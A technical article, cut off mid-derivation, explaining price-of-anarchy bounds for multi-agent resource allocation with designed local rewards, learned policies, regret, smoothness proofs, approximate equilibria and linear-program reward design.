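# Price-of-anarchy guarantees for learned agents with locally designed rewards and limited observation

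## Agents, designed rewards and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a game-theoretic measure of how much a group loses when its members each choose for themselves. It compares the worst outcome that no member could improve for itself by changing only its own choice with the best outcome open to the group. Much of the work on it concerns people and firms with their own interests, such as drivers choosing routes through a shared road network. Engineers also apply it to groups of machines whose individual objectives are set by a designer. They use it to guarantee that, wherever the machines settle, the group achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible result.

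When a team of aerial vehicles responds to an earthquake, each vehicle must pick an area to cover. If two vehicles pick the same area because they cannot communicate, one of them adds nothing. In *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) consider such teams for tasks ranging from search and rescue to fire suppression, and note that damaged infrastructure, limited bandwidth and harsh terrain all interfere with communication.

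A designer can give each vehicle its own reward and prove a price-of-anarchy guarantee for the resulting game. The proof usually assumes that every vehicle finds its best available choice. Real vehicles may instead run trained neural networks, which often find good choices but sometimes miss the best one, and their rewards may count only the teammates whose messages they receive. How much of the guarantee holds for such vehicles?

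### Why designers assign local rewards

The obvious alternative is a central controller that collects every vehicle's position, works out the best assignment and sends out orders. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, name four obstacles to this: the agents are spread over a wide area, some data must stay private, the systems are large, and there is too much information to gather in one place. Computation is also an obstacle, since ten robots with five possible moves each have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint moves at every step, and each added robot multiplies that number by five. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, attributes the poor scaling of fully central control to this exponential growth. Even when the agents act only once, the best assignment can be impractical to compute.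 The general covering problem is NP-hard, as Paccagnan (2018) explains in *Distributed control and game design*, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

In game design, the approach followed here, the designer first gives each agent a local reward, also called a utility, and then supplies an algorithm by which the agents adjust their choices until they settle. Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020), in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*, count it among the strengths of this approach that the rewards determine how good the final behaviour is, while the algorithm determines whether and how the agents reach it. A price-of-anarchy proof concerns the rewards and assumes that the algorithm has got the agents to settle, which is doubtful for trained agents.

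The agents in this approach are programmable machines, as Paccagnan describes them, and are not assumed to be selfish by nature. Game theory is only a set of tools for deriving distributed algorithms with provable performance. The designer can therefore rewrite the agents' objectives, which a government cannot do with real drivers.

### The resource-allocation model

Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, set out a model that covers many such problems. There is a finite set of resources, for instance areas on a map, and resource r has a value v_r. Each agent i chooses a set of resources a_i from the options open to it, and the choices of all n agents together form the joint action a. The welfare, which is what the designer wants to make large, is

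W(a) = Σ_r v_r · w(number of agents using r),

with w(0) = 0. The function w fixes how the worth of a resource changes as more agents use it. In a covering problem w equals 1 for any number of users from one upwards, because a second vehicle over the same area brings nothing new. In a target-assignment problem each vehicle succeeds with some probability p, and j vehicles together secure an expected value of v_r · (1 − (1 − p)^j). With p = 1/2 and a target worth 1, that is 0.5 for one vehicle, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. Both are cases of diminishing returns, or submodularity.

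The local reward of agent i has a similar form, with two changes:

U_i(a) = Σ_r v_r · f(number of observed agents using r), summed over the resources r that agent i has chosen.

First, the designer's reward rule f replaces w. Second, the count includes only agent i and the agents it observes. A directed graph, the information network, shows who observes whom. Observation need not be mutual. A blind agent observes no other agent, though others may observe it. An isolated agent neither observes nor is observed by any other agent.

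Two reward rules are common. Marginal contribution sets f(j) = w(j) − w(j − 1), so an agent earns the welfare it adds to what the agents it observes already provide. Equal share sets f(j) = w(j)/j, so the users of a resource split its worth evenly. With full observation, two vehicles on the target above each earn 0.25 under marginal contribution, for a total of 0.5, and 0.375 under equal share, which adds up to the full welfare of 0.75.

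When every agent observes all the others, marginal contribution ranks an agent's options the same way total welfare does, because the term it subtracts does not depend on that agent's own choice. The two rewards differ in how easily agents learn from them. When all agents receive the total welfare, they cannot easily tell what each of them contributed, a difficulty that *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes as multi-agent credit assignment. An early remedy for learning agents was marginal contribution itself, called the "Wonderful Life" reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. It subtracts from the group's reward the value that reward would have with the agent's own part held at a fixed setting, which removes some of the noise that the other agents' activity creates.

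### Best responses, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A best response is an action that earns an agent the highest local reward available, given what the others are doing. There may be several. A joint action in which every agent plays a best response is a pure Nash equilibrium. In symbols, with a_{-i} for the actions of everyone except i, the condition is

U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) ≥ U_i(a_i′, a_{-i}) for every agent i and every alternative a_i′.

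The price of anarchy of a single game is the welfare of its worst equilibrium divided by W*, the highest welfare that any joint action reaches. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Papers that measure cost instead of welfare often use a ratio that is at least 1, where lower is better. For example, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) divides the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible cost.

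The price of anarchy of a single game is of limited use to a designer. Paccagnan and colleagues consider a designer who must commit to a reward rule without knowing how many agents or resources there will be, or which options each agent will have. The relevant price of anarchy is then the lowest value over all the games that could arise. One bad game puts an upper bound on this value, so an example can disprove a guarantee but cannot prove one. The standard way to prove one is smoothness, an inequality that relates the agents' rewards after a change of action to welfare.

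### A covering game with two agents

Resources A and B are worth 1 each, and each counts once however many agents use it. Agent 1 picks A or B. Agent 2 picks A or stays idle. Each agent observes the other.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Welfare | Rewards under marginal contribution | Rewards under equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A | A | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
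| B | idle | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B | A | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Suppose the designer uses marginal contribution, agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is idle. Agent 1 would also earn 1 on B, so it gains nothing by moving. Agent 2 would add nothing on A, so it would earn 0 there, as it does now. This is therefore an equilibrium, with welfare 1. The optimum, with agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A, is also an equilibrium and has welfare 2, so the price of anarchy of this game is 1/2.

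The bad equilibrium depends on ties, since neither agent would lose reward by moving. Collins and colleagues concentrate on strict equilibria, in which any deviation lowers the deviating agent's reward. Only the optimum is a strict equilibrium here.

Equal share removes the bad equilibrium, since an idle agent 2 could earn 1/2 by joining agent 1 on A. But marginal contribution does better in a game where both agents can use A, worth 1, and each also has a private resource worth 0.4. Under equal share, both agents choose A and earn 0.5 each, so welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.4. Under marginal contribution, a second agent on A would earn nothing, so one agent takes its private resource and welfare reaches 1.4. Grimsman and colleagues use a larger version of this construction in their proofs.

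### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure Nash equilibrium, and agents that keep learning may never settle on one joint action. Regret is still a way to judge such agents. An agent's average regret over T rounds is the average reward its best fixed action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus the average reward it earned. Suppose the two agents above play ten rounds under marginal contribution. Agent 1 always picks A, and agent 2 picks A in four rounds and idles in six. Agent 1 earns 6 in total. It would have earned 10 by always picking B, so its average regret is 0.4. Agent 2 earns nothing and would have earned nothing with any fixed action, so it has no regret.

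The equilibrium concept that matches regret is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action while the others keep to the distribution. If every agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of these equilibria.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is much more permissive than pure Nash equilibrium. In an example of Roughgarden's, four players each choose one of six resources and bear a cost equal to the number of players on it. In every pure equilibrium, they choose different resources and bear a cost of 1 each. The game also has a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average cost of 3/2. In each of its outcomes, two players share a resource and three resources are empty. Players who cycle through these outcomes have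 zero regret, even though in each round somebody could have done better by moving. Every pure Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a welfare guarantee for the larger set can never be higher than one for pure equilibria alone, but it requires much weaker assumptions about the agents.

### Learned policies

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. Amato defines a local policy as a mapping from an agent's own history of actions and observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A learned policy is a rule produced by training. It is typically a neural network whose parameters the training algorithm adjusts so that its actions earn more reward or come closer to those of an expert.

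Such an agent differs from the textbook one in two ways. First, it only approximates best responses. Its training data are finite, and Etesami (2026) observes in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that the problem each agent faces changes as the other agents adapt. An approximate best response is an action whose reward falls short of the best available by at most a stated amount ε or a stated factor.

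Welfare can be far below the optimum even when each agent's reward is close to the best it could get by changing its own action. If the value of B in the two-agent game rises from 1 to 1.1 and rewards are still marginal contributions, agent 1 strictly prefers B. The bad equilibrium disappears, and the only pure equilibrium is the optimum, with welfare 2.1, so the price of anarchy is 1, the best possible value. But if agent 1 tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 in its reward, it may stay on A while agent 2 stays idle, and welfare is again 1, less than half the optimum. Although the example is contrived, it shows that a guarantee for exact equilibria need not carry over to approximate ones without a further argument.

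The other departure is that the agent sees only part of the system. In *Scalable Multi Agent Diffusion Policies for Coverage Control*, Vatnsdal, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for robots that spread out over a simulated square 1,024 metres on a side. Each robot senses a 64-metre square around itself, or 1/256 of the whole area. It also keeps a local map of what it has sensed and receives compact messages from robots within range. The policy samples its actions from a learned distribution. Repeated runs from the same starting positions produced different trajectories, some with better coverage than others, so they are unlikely to all be best responses.

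### What the policy takes in and what the reward counts

"The agent cannot see its teammate" can mean that the teammate's action is missing from the input to the agent's policy or from the calculation of its reward. The difference matters in the two-agent game, with A and B again worth 1 each. If agent 2's reward leaves out agent 1, A always earns agent 2 a reward of 1. Agent 2 then takes A, agent 1 observes this and takes B, and the equilibrium with welfare 1 disappears. If only agent 2's policy lacks the information and the reward still counts both agents, A earns agent 2 nothing whenever agent 1 is there, so staying idle remains a best response and that equilibrium survives. Leaving information out of the reward helps here, but it can also do harm. If agent 1's reward leaves out agent 2, both agents choosing A becomes an equilibrium, in which one of them adds nothing to welfare.

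Work on information networks mostly restricts the reward. Collins and colleagues calculate each agent's marginal contribution only from the actions that reach it. Grimsman and colleagues replace a blind agent's reward with the one it would earn if all other agents were absent, and note that this is only one possible way to model the agents it cannot observe.

Etesami instead restricts what the policy observes. Each player observes only its own state, action and payoff, but the payoff may depend on everyone's states and actions. It therefore carries some indirect information about the other players, even though the policy never observes them. His applications include robots that cover a region and a household with solar panels and a battery, which knows its own stored energy and pays a price for electricity that depends on total demand.

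An agent may also have access to more information during training than after deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralized training with decentralized execution the dominant approach for cooperative agents. During training, a component called the critic estimates the value of joint actions, and it may use the state of the whole system. The policy that chooses an agent's actions receives only that agent's observations, and the critic is not used after training. Vatnsdal and colleagues trained robots in a comparable way without rewards, by having them imitate an expert with access to the full state. Using marginal contribution as a training reward can also require information about the whole system. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, calculating what would have happened without the agent takes either the complete reward function or a simulator that can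 be reset. A team trained in this way has rewards that take every agent into account but policies that receive very little information, which is close to the reverse of the case that the theorems on information networks describe.

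## The smoothness proof and its tolerance for imperfect play

We can't list the equilibria of every game a team of agents might face, so a price-of-anarchy proof has to cover the worst equilibrium without finding it. A smoothness proof does this by comparing an arbitrary joint action with the optimum, one agent at a time. A small change to the proof covers agents that respond imperfectly. We assume for now that each agent's reward takes all the other agents into account.

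### The argument for exact equilibria

Let a be any joint action and let o be an optimal one, with welfare W*. Suppose that agent i alone switches to o_i, its own part of the optimum, while everyone else stays at a. Do the same for every other agent, starting from a each time, and add up what each agent would earn after its own switch. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every a and o,

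Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a).

A large λ means that agents who each switch alone can still earn much of the optimum's value. A large μ means that the current joint action can greatly reduce those earnings, because the other agents already provide what the switching agent would add.

Now let a be a pure Nash equilibrium, and suppose that the rewards never sum to more than the welfare. Then:

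- W(a) ≥ Σ_i U_i(a), because the rewards sum to at most the welfare.
- Σ_i U_i(a) ≥ Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}), because no agent gains by switching alone.
- Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) ≥ λW* − μW(a), because the game is smooth.

Together these give W(a) ≥ λW* − μW(a). Adding μW(a) to both sides and dividing by 1 + μ yields

W(a) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W*.

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once per agent, for the switch to o_i. The agents do not need to know or consider o_i, which appears only in the proof. Roughgarden also shows that the smoothness inequality only has to hold for one optimal o against every a, rather than for every pair of joint actions. The assumption about the sum of the rewards is more restrictive for a designer, because some useful reward rules give rewards that add up to more than the welfare, and those rules need generalized smoothness.

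### Valid utility games

To turn the formula into a number, one has to find λ and μ for a class of games. For welfare problems the standard class is Vetta's valid utility games. Each agent's action is a set of elements, for instance "vehicle 1 covers area A", and the welfare W(a) is V(all elements chosen in a). The function V has diminishing returns, and it never falls when the agents choose more elements. The rewards must meet two conditions:

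- Each agent earns at least the welfare it adds, so U_i(a) ≥ W(a) − W(∅, a_{-i}), where ∅ means that agent i does nothing.
- The rewards sum to at most W(a).

With diminishing returns, marginal contribution and equal share both qualify. Marginal contribution meets the first condition with equality. It pays each agent as if it were the last to arrive, when its contribution is smallest, so the payments cannot exceed the total. Equal share pays out exactly the total, and an equal part of a resource's worth is at least what the last user adds. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with cable internet providers. Each provider enters the cities it can afford to serve and splits each city's value evenly with its competitors there. The welfare is the number of people with access.

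The proof that these games are (1, 1)-smooth starts from the elements chosen in a and adds the agents' optimal actions one by one. Let Z_0 be the set of elements chosen in a, and let Z_i be that set together with o_1, …, o_i. Then

Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) ≥ Σ_i [W(o_i, a_{-i}) − W(∅, a_{-i})] ≥ Σ_i [V(Z_i) − V(Z_{i−1})] = V(Z_n) − V(Z_0) ≥ W(o) − W(a).

The first inequality holds because each agent's reward is at least the welfare it adds. The second follows from diminishing returns, because o_i adds at least as much to the other agents' actions alone as it does to the larger set Z_{i−1}. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum over all agents, leaving V(Z_n) − V(Z_0). Z_n contains every element of the optimum, so its value is at least W(o), and V(Z_0) is W(a) by definition. This gives λ = μ = 1, so every pure equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare.

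No guarantee better than 1/2 is possible for the whole class, because the covering game with two agents has a price of anarchy of 1/2 under marginal contribution. In its bad equilibrium, agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is idle. Agent 1 would earn 1 after switching to B, and agent 2 would earn 0 after switching to A. The sum is 1, and W(o) − W(a) is 2 − 1 = 1, so the smoothness inequality holds with equality.

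Making agents care more about the team does not improve the guarantee of 1/2 for valid utility games. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied agents whose reward is a weighted average of their own payoff and the total welfare, with a weight that may differ from agent to agent. They adapted the smoothness inequality, since such rewards can sum to more than the welfare, and found that the guarantee is the same for all weights. In the covering game, the outcome with welfare 1 remains an equilibrium even if both agents receive the total welfare as their reward, because neither can raise it by moving alone.

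### When the agents do not settle on one joint action

The smoothness argument also works for a probability distribution over joint actions. Suppose the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and write E for the average over it. No agent can gain on average by switching to a fixed action such as o_i, so E[U_i(a)] ≥ E[U_i(o_i, a_{-i})] for every agent. The smoothness inequality holds for every joint action that the distribution can produce, so it also holds on average. The remaining steps are unchanged and give E[W(a)] ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W*. Any bound with a smoothness proof therefore applies to coarse correlated equilibria without loss, a result Roughgarden calls an extension theorem.

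Some valid utility games have no pure equilibrium. The extension can also give these games a useful guarantee, because every finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium and the factor of 1/2 applies to it.

Not every price-of-anarchy proof extends in this way. In some games where agents build a network, the known proofs consider an agent switching to an action that depends on what the others are doing at the equilibrium. Those proofs don't cover an agent that can only compare its average reward with that of one fixed action. A simpler example is a set of parallel links on which delay grows linearly with the number of users. At pure equilibria the total delay is at most 4/3 of the minimum, but Roughgarden notes that no smoothness proof can give 4/3, because equilibria in which the agents randomize can be worse. For valid utility games, the extension doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee,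 since some pure equilibria already have only half the optimal welfare.

### Agents that keep learning

The same argument works with regret. Let e_i be agent i's average regret over T rounds of play. Its best fixed action did at least as well as o_i would have done, so its average reward is at least the average of U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) minus e_i. Summing over the agents and applying the smoothness inequality in every round gives

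average welfare ≥ λW* − μ · (average welfare) − Σ_i e_i,

and therefore

average welfare ≥ (λW* − Σ_i e_i)/(1 + μ).

Suppose ten agents play a valid utility game with W* = 100. With no regret, their average welfare is at least 50. If each has an average regret of 2, the total regret is 20 and the bound falls to (100 − 20)/2 = 40.

Blum and colleagues introduced the term "price of total anarchy" for the ratio between the optimum and the average welfare of agents whose regret vanishes. In valid utility games this ratio tends to 2, which is also the price of anarchy of these games when written with the optimum in the numerator. The result holds whichever learning algorithms the agents use, and they need not all use the same one. It applies to a neural network whose regret happens to be low as well as to an algorithm with a proven regret bound.

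However, the guarantee covers only average welfare over time, so the final joint action can be much worse. Suppose ten vehicles cover ten areas worth 1 each, with marginal-contribution rewards, for 20 rounds. In ten of the rounds they spread out over the ten areas and rotate, so that each vehicle visits every area once. In the other ten they crowd onto a single area, a different one each time. Each vehicle earns 1 in every spread-out round and 0 in every crowded round, for a total of 10. If it had stayed on one fixed area, it would have earned 1 in the single spread-out round when it was assigned that area and 1 in each of the nine rounds when the crowd was elsewhere, also for a total of 10, so no vehicle has regret. Average welfare is 5.5, just above the guaranteed 5. But if the last round is a crowded one and an engineer then freezes the vehicles' choices, the deployed team covers only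 one of the ten areas.

The vehicles could avoid this by using a shared random number to pick one of the 20 rounds and repeating what they did in it. This has an expected welfare of 5.5 but requires some coordination at deployment. Waiting for the agents to settle may not help. Blum and colleagues describe sellers who choose locations on a graph and rotate forever without regret, even though in every round one of them could do better by moving.

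Averages are also a poor guide when the designer cares about the worst-off part of a system. Blum and colleagues analyze jobs that choose among n identical links, where the objective is the load on the busiest link. At a Nash equilibrium, that load is at most O(log n/log log n) times the optimum. When the jobs only have no regret, the ratio can be on the order of √n. Low regret limits each job's average delay, but in every round some link may have a very high load.

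### How quickly regret falls

Simple algorithms can achieve low regret. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, analyzes smooth fictitious play, a rule that chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its average payoff so far. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each agent has at most m actions, every agent's average regret falls below ε after on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the number of actions but quadruples when the target regret is halved.

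This rule requires the payoff that each action would have earned. An agent that observes only the payoff of the action it took can also keep its regret small, as *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains. It does not have to observe its teammates directly if its payoff reflects their actions.

The welfare bound depends only on the sum of the agents' regrets, which makes faster guarantees possible. An agent that adapts well enough to beat every fixed action has negative regret, which offsets a teammate's positive regret. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) bounds the sum directly for agents that all use optimistic gradient descent, an algorithm that adjusts each agent's strategy using a prediction of the next payoffs. The shortfall in average welfare then shrinks in proportion to 1/m after m rounds. It shrinks faster still when the agents have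 played a series of similar games and start each new one from what worked in the earlier ones.

Agents must achieve low regret, and some plausible learning rules do not achieve it. Blum and colleagues cite valid utility games in which n agents keep best-responding to the current joint action and obtain only about 1/n of the optimum. An agent that minimized its regret in those games would earn far more.

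A regret-based guarantee can also hold when some agents do not learn at all. Blum and colleagues prove that if k agents have vanishing regret in a valid utility game, and any number of others join them and behave arbitrarily, the average welfare is still at least half of what the k agents could have achieved on their own. Ten well-trained vehicles that could cover 100 by themselves would thus average at least 50 alongside faulty ones. This bound is relative to the optimum for the ten, which may be well below the optimum for the whole team. It also requires that the faulty vehicles' presence cannot reduce welfare, which allows for a vehicle that wanders aimlessly but not for one that jams the others' sensors.

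### Errors in reward units and errors as a factor

The bound with regret subtracts the sum of the agents' regrets. With W* = 100 and a regret of 2 per agent, it guarantees a welfare of 40 for ten agents, 25 for 25 agents and 0 for 50. Welfare can actually fall to 0 in the last case. If each of the 50 agents has a private resource worth 2 but stays idle, then each has a regret of 2, W* is 100 and the welfare is 0.

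Whether this matters depends on how the optimum grows with the team. If the optimum for 50 agents were 500 instead of 100, the guarantee would be (500 − 100)/2 = 200, or 40 percent of the optimum, the same share as for ten agents. The problem is serious when many agents crowd around a few resources and W* hardly increases as agents are added. Each agent must then learn more accurately as the team grows. Under the guarantee for smooth fictitious play, the number of rounds needed to keep the total regret of n agents below a fixed amount grows with n².

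One can instead measure each agent's error as a factor. Suppose the best available reward is at most 1 + δ times what each agent earns, so that (1 + δ) · U_i(a) ≥ U_i(o_i, a_{-i}). The proof then runs

(1 + δ) · W(a) ≥ (1 + δ) · Σ_i U_i(a) ≥ Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) ≥ λW* − μW(a),

which gives

W(a) ≥ λ/(1 + δ + μ) · W*.

Roughgarden states the same result in terms of the fraction 1 − ε of its best-response reward that each agent secures, where 1 − ε = 1/(1 + δ). In valid utility games the bound is 1/(2 + δ), regardless of the number of agents. It is about 0.476 if each agent could earn 10 percent more by switching to its best response, 0.4 if it could earn 50 percent more, and 1/3 if it could earn twice as much.

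The factor form also covers learning over time. An agent may have too many actions to compute a best response, for instance when it picks a set of areas within a fuel budget. Suppose it has a method that always comes within a factor β of the best choice, and its reward is a linear function of the elements it picks. A known construction then lets it come within nearly the same factor of its best fixed action over time. Blum and colleagues show that the optimum is then at most 1 + β times the average welfare. With β = 1 + δ, this matches the bound of 1/(2 + δ).

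The drawback of measuring an agent's error as a factor of its best response is that this gives small rewards as much weight as large ones. An agent that earns 0 when it could have earned 0.01 is not within any factor of its best response, so the bound no longer applies. This can easily happen under marginal-contribution rewards, since an agent on a crowded resource often earns exactly 0. If error is measured in reward units instead, the same mistake lowers a guarantee of 50 by only 0.005. An engineer who can measure the agents' errors can calculate both bounds and use the higher one.

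Neither formula can be improved for valid utility games as a whole. The two-agent covering game shows this when the value of B is raised from 1 to 1 + δ and rewards are still marginal contributions. Agent 1 stays on A and earns 1, although it could earn 1 + δ on B, which is the limit of the permitted factor. Agent 2 stays idle and could not earn anything on A. The welfare is 1 and the optimum is 2 + δ, exactly the ratio in the factor bound. Agent 1's error in reward units is δ and agent 2's is 0, so the other bound is (2 + δ − δ)/2 = 1, which also equals the welfare.

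As in the earlier case with B worth 1.1, the price of anarchy for exact equilibria is 1 for every positive δ. With δ = 0.001, an agent that overlooks a gain of a tenth of a percent can leave the team at about half the optimal welfare. Finding that all the exact equilibria of one game are good therefore gives a designer little protection against small errors. The smoothness bound for the whole class is lower, at 1/2, but an error of this size reduces it only to 1/2.001.

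### Approximate equilibria in congestion games

Researchers have worked out the effect of approximate play in most detail for congestion games, in which the cost of using a resource rises with its number of users, as in road traffic. The ratios below compare costs, so lower is better. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, every agent's cost is at most 1 + ε times its cost after its best switch.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, treat costs that grow linearly with the number of users. For separate agents that each count as one user, the worst-case ratio is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) up to ε = 1/3 and 11(1 + ε)/(4 − ε) from there to ε = 5/4. For traffic made up of countless drivers, each too small to affect the delay alone, it is 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε) up to ε = 1. These formulas give the following values:

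| Tolerance ε | Worst-case cost ratio, separate agents | Worst-case cost ratio, countless small drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 1.52 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 4 |

The guarantee thus weakens faster than the tolerance grows. For separate agents, a tolerance of 10 percent raises the worst-case ratio by about 16 percent, and a tolerance of 100 percent nearly triples it. The best values of λ and μ for exact equilibria also stop being the best as ε grows. With λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the smoothness bound is already 10 at ε = 1, and there is no bound once ε reaches 2. Choosing new values of λ and μ for each ε keeps the guarantee finite.

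These worst cases are no worse when agents never settle. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (Bilò, 2018) proves that, in a broad family of congestion games, approximate pure equilibria and approximate coarse correlated equilibria have the same worst-case ratio at any given tolerance. The family includes games in which an agent's perceived cost is a weighted combination of everyone's costs. The result also holds for some objectives to which the standard smoothness argument does not apply.

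A worst-case ratio compares approximate play with the optimum, but an engineer may also want to know how much worse approximate play is than exact play in the same system. Cheng and Jiang (2026) answer this for countless small users in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* If delays are polynomials of degree d and the tolerance ε is small, the total cost can differ from that of an exact equilibrium by a fraction of about √(dε) in either direction, regardless of the number of resources. For linear delays, a tolerance of 1 percent can therefore change the total cost by about 10 percent.

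Imperfect play can also reduce travel time. Cheng and Jiang connect ten copies of a small network in a row, each with one road that slows down as it fills and one with a constant delay. Suppose each tenth of the traffic takes the constant road in a different copy and the other road in the remaining nine. Everyone's route is then about 1 percent slower than the fastest one available, but everyone's travel time is 9 percent lower than at the exact equilibrium. In networks that consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side, tolerance ε can raise the total cost by at most a fraction ε.

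With countless small users, all exact equilibria have the same total cost, and the cost of approximate equilibria approaches that total as the tolerance shrinks. This need not hold for a team of a few robots. In the two-agent covering game, the gap does not close as δ shrinks.

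## Computing the best reward rule when every agent sees the others

The guarantee of 1/2 for valid utility games applies to both marginal contribution and equal share, so it does not help a designer choose between them. The designer could instead compute a smoothness bound for every candidate rule and adopt the rule with the highest bound. In resource-allocation games this procedure leads to equal share, which is not the best rule for covering problems with more than two agents.

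### Why classical smoothness favours equal share

The classical proof requires a rule's rewards to sum to at most the welfare. Among rules that meet this condition, higher rewards can only improve the bound, because the left side of the smoothness inequality is a sum of rewards. Equal share is the only rule whose rewards always sum to exactly the welfare, so Paccagnan and colleagues conclude that no rule has a better smoothness bound.

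The smoothness bound also depends on the scale of the rewards, which has no effect on the equilibria. If a designer halves every reward, each agent still ranks its options as before, but a game that was (1, 1)-smooth becomes (1/2, 1/2)-smooth, and the bound drops from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. A rule that distributes less than the whole welfare can therefore have a much better guarantee than its smoothness bound.

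One such rule applies to covering problems. It gives a lone user the full value of a resource, each of two users 0.418 of it, and each of three users 0.254, so two users together receive only 0.84 of the value. The smoothness bound for this rule is at most 1/2, the same as for equal share. Its true price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, whereas that of equal share is 1/2 when the number of agents is unlimited. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not improve the smoothness bound, because a lone user already receives the resource's full value.

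### Generalized smoothness

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, repair the method by putting the agents' current rewards into the inequality. A game is (λ, μ)-generalized smooth, with λ > 0 and μ > −1, if for all joint actions a and o

Σ_i U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) − Σ_i U_i(a) + W(a) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a).

When the rewards sum to exactly the welfare, the second and third terms cancel and the classical inequality remains. The proof of the bound is even shorter than before. Let a be a pure Nash equilibrium and o an optimal joint action. No agent gains by switching to o_i, so the first sum is at most the second, and the left side is at most W(a). Hence

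W(a) ≥ λW* − μW(a), which gives W(a) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W*.

The proof doesn't depend on how the sum of the rewards compares with the welfare, so it covers rules whose rewards add up to less or more than the welfare. Multiplying every reward by γ also leaves the guarantee unchanged, because it replaces λ with γλ and 1 + μ with γ(1 + μ) in the inequality, and the ratio of the two terms stays the same.

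The bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria by the same averaging as in the classical proof. The argument uses only the sum of the agents' gains from switching, so it would hold even if one agent could gain, as long as the others would together lose at least as much by their own switches.

### Counting each resource's users

A designer still has to find the best λ and μ for a given reward rule, over infinitely many possible games. Paccagnan and colleagues reduce this search to a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

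They start from any game, its worst equilibrium and an optimal joint action, and delete all other actions. Each agent then has at most two options, its equilibrium action and its optimal one. The equilibrium survives, because the agents now have fewer ways to deviate, and the ratio between the two welfares is unchanged. Three numbers are enough to describe how the agents use each resource:

- a is the number of agents that use it only at the equilibrium.
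- x is the number that use it in both joint actions.
- b is the number that use it only at the optimum.

In the rest of this derivation, a is a count, not a joint action. A resource of value v has a + x users at the equilibrium and b + x at the optimum, so it contributes v · w(a + x) to the equilibrium welfare and v · w(b + x) to the optimal welfare.

Now let each agent switch alone to its optimal action, as in a smoothness proof. The x agents that use the resource either way still earn v · f(a + x) each. Each of the b newcomers finds a + x users already there and earns v · f(a + x + 1). The other a agents leave and earn nothing from it. On this resource, the agents' equilibrium rewards therefore exceed their rewards after switching by

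v · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)].

At an equilibrium, the sum of these differences over all resources cannot be negative. Let θ(a, x, b) be the total value of all resources with a given triple, and scale the values so that the equilibrium welfare is 1. The worst game is then the solution of this program:

- maximize Σ θ(a, x, b) · w(b + x), the optimal welfare,
- subject to Σ θ(a, x, b) · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] ≥ 0,
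- and Σ θ(a, x, b) · w(a + x) = 1, with every θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0.

The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum. For ten agents there are 285 possible triples, and so 285 unknowns, no matter how many resources or actions the games have.

The program gives the exact price of anarchy, even though it requires only that the agents' gains from switching separately do not add up to a positive total, whereas an equilibrium requires that no single agent gain. Paccagnan and colleagues prove this by using the solution θ to build a game in which all agents are in the same position. For every triple, they place n equally valuable resources in a circle. Each agent's equilibrium action takes a + x consecutive resources, starting from its own place in the circle, and its optimal action takes b + x consecutive resources, x of which overlap with the equilibrium action. Every agent then faces the same comparison,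 so if the group does not gain in total, no single agent gains either, and the game attains the price of anarchy that the program computes.

### From the exact guarantee to the best rule

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program in which unknowns and constraints change places. Here both have the same optimal value, and the dual has just two unknowns, μ and λ ≥ 0. It minimizes μ subject to one constraint per triple:

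w(b + x) + λ · [a · f(a + x) − b · f(a + x + 1)] ≤ μ · w(a + x),

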